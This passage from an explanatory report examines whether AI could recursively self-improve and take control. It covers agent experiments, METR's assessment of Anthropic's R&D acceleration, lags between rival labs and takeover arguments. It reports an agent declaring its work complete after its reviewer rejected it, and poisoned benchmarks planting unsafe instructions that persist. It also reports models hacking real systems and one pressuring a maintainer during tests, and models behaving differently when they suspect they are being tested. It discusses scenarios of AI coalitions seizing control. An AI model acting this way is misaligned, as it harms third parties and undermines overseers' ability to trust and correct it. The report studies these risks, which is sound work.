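AI agents show other weaknesses in longer research projects. R&D World describes an experiment that gave AI agents $3,000 each to spend on research. Two agents used less than half of the money. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used up its budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. The agents were also bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. OpenAI has since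 released the stronger GPT-6 models, so these failures may not last. But an agent that gives up early or wastes its budget could not run a long research programme by itself.

### From small loops to a runaway system

Wen (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates. That is only weak evidence about what a large AI company could achieve. AIDE² took only about two hours per rewrite because it never trained a new model. A company could use far more compute and improve its models as well, but each round would then take much longer. So far, gains in the harness experiments have levelled off, which fits Ord's view that changing the harness alone soon stops helping.

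The experiments give some evidence that a gain would not stay with one project, which counts against a takeover. The harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine improved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its developers published the code. A company could keep a better harness secret, but a rival that obtained it could probably use it straight away. Experiments with frozen models can't show whether the same would be true of a new training method or model.

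Hanson's case for large communities over isolated projects would be weaker if many copies of a single AI could form a community. *What Improves* cites a study in which AI agents that learned from one another did not consistently outperform agents that learned independently with the same resources. If that remains true of stronger systems, running thousands of copies that share their findings would help a single project less than one might expect.

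All these systems worked on tasks that people had chosen, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents ran inside restricted computing environments. The experiments did not measure whether an agent could overcome human opposition or would want to. But *What Improves* describes a study that bears on whether people could keep control of a self-improving system. Researchers showed that tampering with the benchmark that guides a self-modifying coding agent can lead it to adopt unsafe instructions, and that later versions can keep those instructions even when improved with a clean benchmark. Unlike the deliberate corruption that Ord warned of, this flaw passed between versions without any AI needing a bad goal.

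## Measurements inside AI companies

The experiments with self-improving agents mostly left the underlying model unchanged, whereas AI companies train new ones. Finding out whether AI is speeding up that work requires a company's internal records, which companies rarely show to outsiders. The main exception so far is METR's study of Anthropic in the second half of 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

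METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included results for unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

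METR first examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

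The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be the misleading figure.

Outsiders had seen less of a change because they could not see the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the scores of the internal models rule out the view that progress took one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone looking only at released models, he says, could argue for that view. The gap between internal and released models may also help explain why METR's August search of public records found no clear acceleration in algorithms.

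METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also puts AI's contribution at 1.7.

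METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of compute or data. Lorica reports that it found no obvious one that would do so over the next year. This matters because in several of the mathematical models, progress stalls for lack of experiments. However, outsiders cannot check the finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic withheld

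Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could say when this affected its conclusions. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and forecasts for future models, and details of bottlenecks.

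The public can therefore see a benchmark trend that supports the doubling, but has to take the 80% largely on trust. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR's team also disagreed among themselves.

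METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

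Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want its progress to look fast. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and the company's own published estimate was lower than METR's. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So METR probably didn't just find what it or Anthropic wanted to find.

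A more serious limitation is that METR's estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic could be getting twice as fast at improving its models on such tasks without getting much faster at improving them on work that is hard to define. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, so the scores are a less useful measure of how much better each new model is.

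### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates how much more, working backwards from a doubled pace in three steps. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

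First, she treats an AI system's capability as the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier measures how much better algorithms have made each unit of training compute. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to add 1 unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from 2 units a year to 4 while training compute still adds only 1, algorithms have to add 3, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, which fits METR's finding.

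Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally:

progress in algorithms = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, research labour has to go 4 times as fast to double progress and 9 times as fast to triple it.

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from company data, 2.58 and roughly zero. If labour can replace compute more easily, with an elasticity of 2, about 3.3 to 6 times the labour would be enough to double progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could quite do so. METR's estimate is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments. It would be weaker evidence if Anthropic had also moved compute from other uses into experiments, because METR ruled out only faster growth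 in training compute.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. That would help far more than having ten times the staff, because ten people on a project rarely do ten times the work of one.

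The result depends heavily on the chain's starting figure. If the overall pace is 1.4 times the old pace, the first two steps give about 3 times the labour instead of 4 to 9 times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, close to her own estimate. But such reports are a weak check on it. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Earlier in the year, Anthropic staff had estimated a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that this was literally true, meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

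A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach if AI leaves any large part of the job untouched. Suppose meetings, interpreting results and choosing what to try next used to take a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI doesn't help with them. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could work at most five times as fast. So if Cotra's figure is right, AI must already be helping with some of the thinking as well as the programming.

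### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in AI helping researchers make the next one sooner. If researchers already do a year's work in about a month, they may soon need even less time. She writes that naively extrapolating this trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

This also assumes that AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. METR's doubling can't establish that by itself. A pace that has doubled could keep doubling, or it could level off because AI has taken over the tasks it is good at and the rest are much harder. The two cases can look much the same at first in the growth equation.

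Lifland and colleagues find one sign of compounding. They infer from METR's figures that recent points on the Epoch index have each sped up AI research by a larger factor than earlier points did. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this speedup has to reach about 15% per point before progress accelerates by itself. The speedup may be rising towards that level, but the change is inferred from one uncertain estimate, which is a poor basis for predicting when it will get there.

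Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that even a one-time doubling in the pace of AI progress would bring much more dangerous systems considerably closer. That is true, but it would leave people more time than Cotra's extrapolation does. It would also fall well short of an intelligence explosion, because progress would stay at twice the old pace rather than keep accelerating.

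### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
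- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report estimating that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

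METR reviewed this part of the August report alongside its main assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's 15 July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani).

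By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Based on METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

Part of the disagreement may come from different baselines. The policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR compared the past year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress without much help from AI, its current pace could be double METR's baseline but less than double the policy's. The second condition is also ambiguous. With an overall factor of 1.9 and 80% of the rise due to AI, one could argue either that AI is plainly the main cause or that AI alone has not doubled the pace.

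A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company's factor is above or below 2. The danger would hardly differ between 1.97 and 2, so telling the public in August that the factor was roughly 2 would have been more informative.

METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for a related reason. The report argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

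### Who writes the code

Anthropic has also published figures on how its staff use AI. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that in May 2026 it succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier.

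In another internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If an engineer spent half of each week writing code and AI now wrote 100% of it, the engineer could get at most twice as much done. The test with the training code is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because faster training code directly helps to build the next model. But making one program 52 times as fast doesn't make the company's whole training process 52 times as fast.

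Supervision has also become lighter. Until 2025, Anthropic's staff mainly used chatbots to write short pieces of code to paste into their own files. Anthropic says agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, while engineers direct the work and review the results. If each engineer merges eight times as much code, there is eight times as much to review, so either people review each change less carefully or AI does some of the reviewing.

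Anthropic has also published a graph of how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

*AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading AI companies disclosed in the same week of September that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. But METR understood from Anthropic's researchers that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. The researchers did see "signs of life", which suggested to them that this could happen soon.

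### The case for doubt

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) set out a sceptical view of recursive self-improvement in September, six weeks before METR published its assessment. Sceptics have since found it harder to deny that AI speeds up AI research, but they still have good reasons to doubt that the speed-up will grow into an explosion.

The models' main weakness is judgement. On 20 November, METR published a second study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements, including some that people do when they research AI. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).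 In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Part of the reason is probably that companies rely on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to use for choosing a new research direction, because the results may take months and people may still disagree about them. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that he said researchers need to do much more work to understand the gap.

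One reply is that AI research may need less of this judgement than people thought. Linch takes METR's assessment as strong evidence that AI research is more like a well-defined field such as mathematics than like running a business. AI companies can check many of their ideas by training a small model and looking at its score. But Anthropic's researchers still supply the judgement, so AI could have produced a large speed-up so far while having little of it. If AI keeps speeding up everything else, the part that people do will take up a growing share of the total time. The objection about judgement therefore counts more against Cotra's extrapolation than against METR's estimate.

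Another reason for doubt is that much of the rise in spring 2026 came from one model, Claude Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated the time horizon of its preview version at 87 hours, up from about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, and reported that it completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. AI may have sped up Anthropic's research, or Mythos may simply have been a much larger model. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, stayed on the older trend. METR saw the company's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but one unusually large model is compatible with steady overall growth. Results from more models released after Mythos would help show whether progress jumped once or has sped up lastingly.

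### Many agents and many people

METR's assessment is the strongest evidence so far for the first of the five claims, that AI speeds up AI research. The remaining doubts are mostly about how large the effect is.

The assessment also bears on whether people could react in time. A doubled pace does not make that impossible, but the reviewers were already well behind. METR took until 5 November, nearly four months, to publish its finding that Anthropic's 15 July models may have crossed a warning threshold. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress by then. If the pace doubled again and the next review took as long, that figure would be about fifteen months. Reviewers based permanently at the company could shorten the delay if they were allowed to publish what they found.

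The redactions are mixed evidence about whether gains stay within one company. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't know but could use. Secrecy may therefore protect its lead for now, but rivals could get the same gains through a leak, a departing employee or an independent discovery.

METR studied Anthropic at a time when people chose the projects, allocated the chips and decided which changes to keep, while many AI agents did a growing part of the work. It did not measure whether Anthropic's lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, or whether Anthropic's models would use such an advantage against human wishes. Thousands of copies of Claude working towards a shared aim could count as a single system, but Anthropic's researchers are not part of it. To match the takeover scenario, the copies would have to be able to carry on without those researchers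 and against their wishes. In October 2026, they still needed people for the most important parts of training their successor.

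## Whether one system could pull ahead and take control

A sudden takeover would need a much larger lead than the one Anthropic held in November. Anthropic set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 9 November, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, and Hong places the two companies' models together at the top of the index.

### Weeks between leaders, months to the followers

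The leading developers were also close together in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Epoch AI's trend is 14 points a year, so one point equals about 26 days of progress.

Which model leads also depends on the skill being measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points above Fable 5.1 overall, or about seven weeks ahead, but three points below it on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models in eleven fields, from chip design to law, and found that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was best overall but bad at software engineering. AI research consists largely of programming,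 so the company with the best general model may not be the one whose research speeds up most.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long each open model's weights came out after the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

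Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI calculated in May that open models had been four months behind on average since January. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months on hacking and other security skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, so public scores may understate the lag. Chinese models, many of which are open, trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

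If these lags persist, an ability that only one company has today will be available to almost anyone within about a year. A system that depended on being the only one with that ability would have to act before then. The lags could lengthen if developers stopped publishing weights, and both Meta and Alibaba have wavered about whether to keep publishing theirs.

### How rivals catch up

Hanson expected improvements to leak between competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much such leaks help a company with a tenth of a leader's compute.

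Ideas spread fairly quickly between AI developers. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. Yudkowsky had used AlphaFold 2 as an example of a system that only DeepMind knew how to put together, so the academics' near-success counts against his view that such knowledge stays with one team. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less compute.

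Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, but this can help the leading company as much as its rivals. The richest companies often hire from the others, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

A weaker company can also train its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that the method can cut the compute a company needs several-fold, but small models learn less from it. On a mathematics competition where DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A leader could make copying harder by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers.

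Chips are harder to get than ideas. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. Even a company that learned all of a leader's methods on the day of a release might need three months to train a model with them, while the leader moved further ahead. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference, though they may rent chips abroad or smuggle them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

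Smaller companies are only a weak check on a leader. The few rivals that also have enormous amounts of compute are a stronger check, because they can test a new idea at full scale as soon as they learn of it. If Anthropic were the leader, these rivals would include OpenAI and Google.

### What a release date hides

All these comparisons use public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same week, one after keeping its model private for five months and the other after one month. Outsiders would see a tie, although the first company had been four months ahead. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but didn't study OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models, so its assessment can't show how far apart the companies are.

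Hidden gaps may also grow as AI becomes more useful for research. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best AI on their own research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Christiano's case for gradual progress assumed that companies would sell a slightly worse system before anyone built a much stronger one. A company might prefer to keep that system to itself if it was worth more as a researcher than as a product. But the company would lose the income that pays for its chips, and its investors might not be willing to make up the difference for long.

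### How long a lead has to be

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even fairly gradual progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. By "gradual" he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. His argument went like this:

1. For much of history, a technological lead of 30 years was probably too short to let its holder dominate the world. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has probably been long enough.
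2. This suggests that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. At 10 to 100 times the pace, it would be between 3 years and 0.3 years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and one AI project might have such a lead and keep it for a few years.

He later found a mistake in the last step, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use.

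The table applies this to a project that starts two months ahead at the ordinary pace of progress, assuming that a decisive advantage requires a lead equal to 30 years of progress at that pace.

| Pace of progress | Lead needed | Actual lead if projects share nothing | Actual lead if all new ideas are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 years | 2 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 3 years | 2 months | 6 days |
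| 100 times | 3.6 months | 2 months | 15 hours |

If the projects share nothing, the two-month lead becomes decisive at 180 times the ordinary pace. If all new ideas are public, the lead never becomes decisive, because it shrinks as fast as the lead a project would need. Ord's warning about a widening gap applies when the rival stays the same few months behind.

Open-weight models hint at which case is closer to reality. The frontier of the Epoch index has moved more than twice as fast since September 2024 as before. If open developers had kept up mainly by using public ideas, their lag in days should have fallen by more than half, but it doesn't seem to have fallen at all. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, and the major open models he lists since then have been 64 to 175 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three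 months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. When the frontier moves faster, a steady lag means a wider gap in capability, as Ord predicted. This evidence is thin because it rests on a few releases and two different indexes.

The lag can also close quickly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of four tests. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o were less than two points apart on a newer set of tests.

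The 30-year figure is the weakest part of the argument because it is a guess based on history. Kokotajlo calls his own model "a bit janky". When a commenter on his review asked whether the power to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time, he replied that it might, and that a model built that way would probably be better.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why no one took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. He answered that competitors then had decades to copy from an entire economy, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas inside one building and might need to do so for only a few months. Leaks and spying depend largely on people, so they may not speed up as much as the technology does. Kokotajlo thinks this probably makes a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but he isn't sure it outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads. He still thinks a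 company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage.

### Countries and companies

Christiano agreed with part of this. Kokotajlo quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He did not think a company could plausibly do the same.

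Unlike a company with a better model, a country has an army, a tax base and control over the companies inside its borders, and it could seize their data centres. By the same rough rule as in the table, if neither side learned from the other, a seven-month American lead over China would become decisive at about 50 times the ordinary pace of progress, while a company's two-month lead would need 180 times. But the seven-month lead is in language models. The military lead could be much shorter, because turning better models into better weapons takes factories and testing.

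Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government. He imagines the company using AI to take over the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the company. Small groups have often gained control of large organisations, so this route needs a much smaller advantage than a war does. But whoever captured the American government would still need a decisive advantage over China, Russia and every other country with its own army and its own AI.

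Nobody knows how large an advantage an AI would need to take control. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review proposed an upper limit, which is that an AI with resources equal to more than half of the world economy could probably win by military force alone. An AI that was extraordinarily good at persuasion might need far less. Another commenter distinguished a broad advantage across many abilities from a tall one, an overwhelming lead in a single important ability. We can learn little about tall advantages from the smooth rise of a general index, and the sharp improvement in hacking in 2026 shows that one skill can advance well ahead of the others.

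### When one model runs as thousands of copies

Companies run many copies of each model at once, so a "single" AI could be many copies of one model. Stewart reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Only a few companies make the leading models, so a large share of these agents could be copies of a handful of systems.

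Copies that work for one project and share what they find count as a single system here, but copies that work for different customers and never communicate are harder to classify, because the same training gives them much the same dispositions. If a model tends to break its instructions in a certain kind of situation, every copy in that situation will tend to do so, even if the copies never communicate or plan together.

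That alone would not make them one agent. A model whose goal is to finish its own task will work against its copies when their tasks conflict. For example, one copy might be defending a company's network while another tests ways into it. The same distinction decided whether a copy of Salib's paper-clip AI would further the original's goal. To take over together, the copies would need an aim that doesn't depend on which copy achieves it, and some way to act at the right time.

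If they had both, competition between AI companies would offer less protection than you would expect from benchmark scores. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, but most banks, ministries and laboratories use the same one. A shared aim in that model would already be present almost everywhere, even though the model had no lead over the other two.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter covered one case in July, when OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*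 (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

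This is direct evidence that AI systems can take serious actions their developers don't want, even when they can recognise those actions as harmful. The replays are also relevant to the question of copies, because the tendency to attack reappeared in fresh runs of the same model. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

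Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an existential risk from an AI acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The incidents involved real hacking ability, enough autonomy to carry out an attack, and access that people had given the models by mistake or for a test. Safeguards were also weak, partly because the British institute had deliberately turned off those against hacking.

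The incidents fall furthest short of a takeover in persistence and strategic competence. Anthropic describes models trying to complete an assigned task, and it found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. To take over, an AI would have to keep its access while people tried to remove it, find hardware its developers didn't control, and use each success to prepare for the next over weeks or months. The ability to break into systems would help with all of this. But if people stopped cooperating, the AI would also need to run power stations and chip factories, which requires far more than the ability to enter a company's network.

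The incidents also involved models from four rival developers, which suggests that unwanted action is a common result of current training methods. Such action would remain a problem even if no developer pulled ahead.

### Losing control without a winner

Several AI systems might take control together. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AIs deciding that it is time to defect and joining a coalition "in which AIs call the shots instead of humans", which he compares to a coup or a revolution. Such a coup is a version of a failure Christiano had described, and when Kokotajlo wrote the review, he thought it was perhaps the most plausible way for AI to end in disaster. No member of the coalition would need a decisive advantage on its own, so a close race between developers would not prevent it.

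Unlike a single system, members of a coalition would have to find one another, agree on what each would get, and trust that none would report the plan or turn on the rest afterwards. Copies of one model with a shared aim could avoid most of these problems, but models from different companies with different goals could not, and people might be able to win some of them over. Monitoring communication between AI agents would make such a coalition harder to form.

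People could also lose control without any plot by an AI, by handing over decisions one at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when essential institutions depend on the same models, failures may no longer be isolated. Suppose ten banks use ten unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of making a certain serious error on a given day. The chance that all ten make it that day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten banks use the same system, and any error it makes occurs at every bank at once, the chance is 1%.

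An error of that kind could be a disaster, but people could recover from it. The permanent loss of influence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe could happen while people stayed alive and even became richer, which might make it hard to notice. Officials who rely on AI for years may lose the staff and knowledge to do the work themselves. They would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would mean shutting down hospitals or payments.

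Kokotajlo shifted his attention from decisive strategic advantage to "points of no return", after which people can no longer change the outcome. Such a point could come well before any AI is strong enough to defeat all opposition, or even if none ever is.

Close competition makes a takeover by one system less likely, but it can make a gradual loss of human control more likely. A company or an army that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so each may hand over more decisions to AI than it would without rivals.

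## What experts and forecasters expect

Many experts expect AI to speed up AI research, and some fear that people will soon lose control of AI. They have rarely estimated the probability of a sudden takeover by a single system. Most of their forecasts are about faster progress, or about a takeover by any number of AI systems at any speed.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, about 14% of the 182 they invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits. Two earlier studies interviewed only eight and five researchers, mainly about bottlenecks and when AI might take over research tasks.

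The interviewers asked 25 researchers whether they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI would come to improve without human help and beyond human comprehension, and whether they doubted any part of it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, but 20 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many therefore doubted that an explosion would happen but still took the danger seriously.

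Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants gave several explanations for this difference, which don't settle who is right. They said that company staff see the newest systems, but also that companies attract believers and benefit when investors have high expectations. They said that universities reward scepticism, and one PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being derided as "a bit of a crackpot".

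The study can't show how common these views are, because the interviewers found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and many of the others through papers or workshops on self-improving AI. The answers have also aged. One participant expected METR's time horizon to reach 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings of about four months each, which would have been in spring 2027. By one estimate, the preview version of Claude Mythos passed 40 hours about a year earlier.

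### The odds of a threefold acceleration

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people for probabilities. Eight had experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general forecasting questions.

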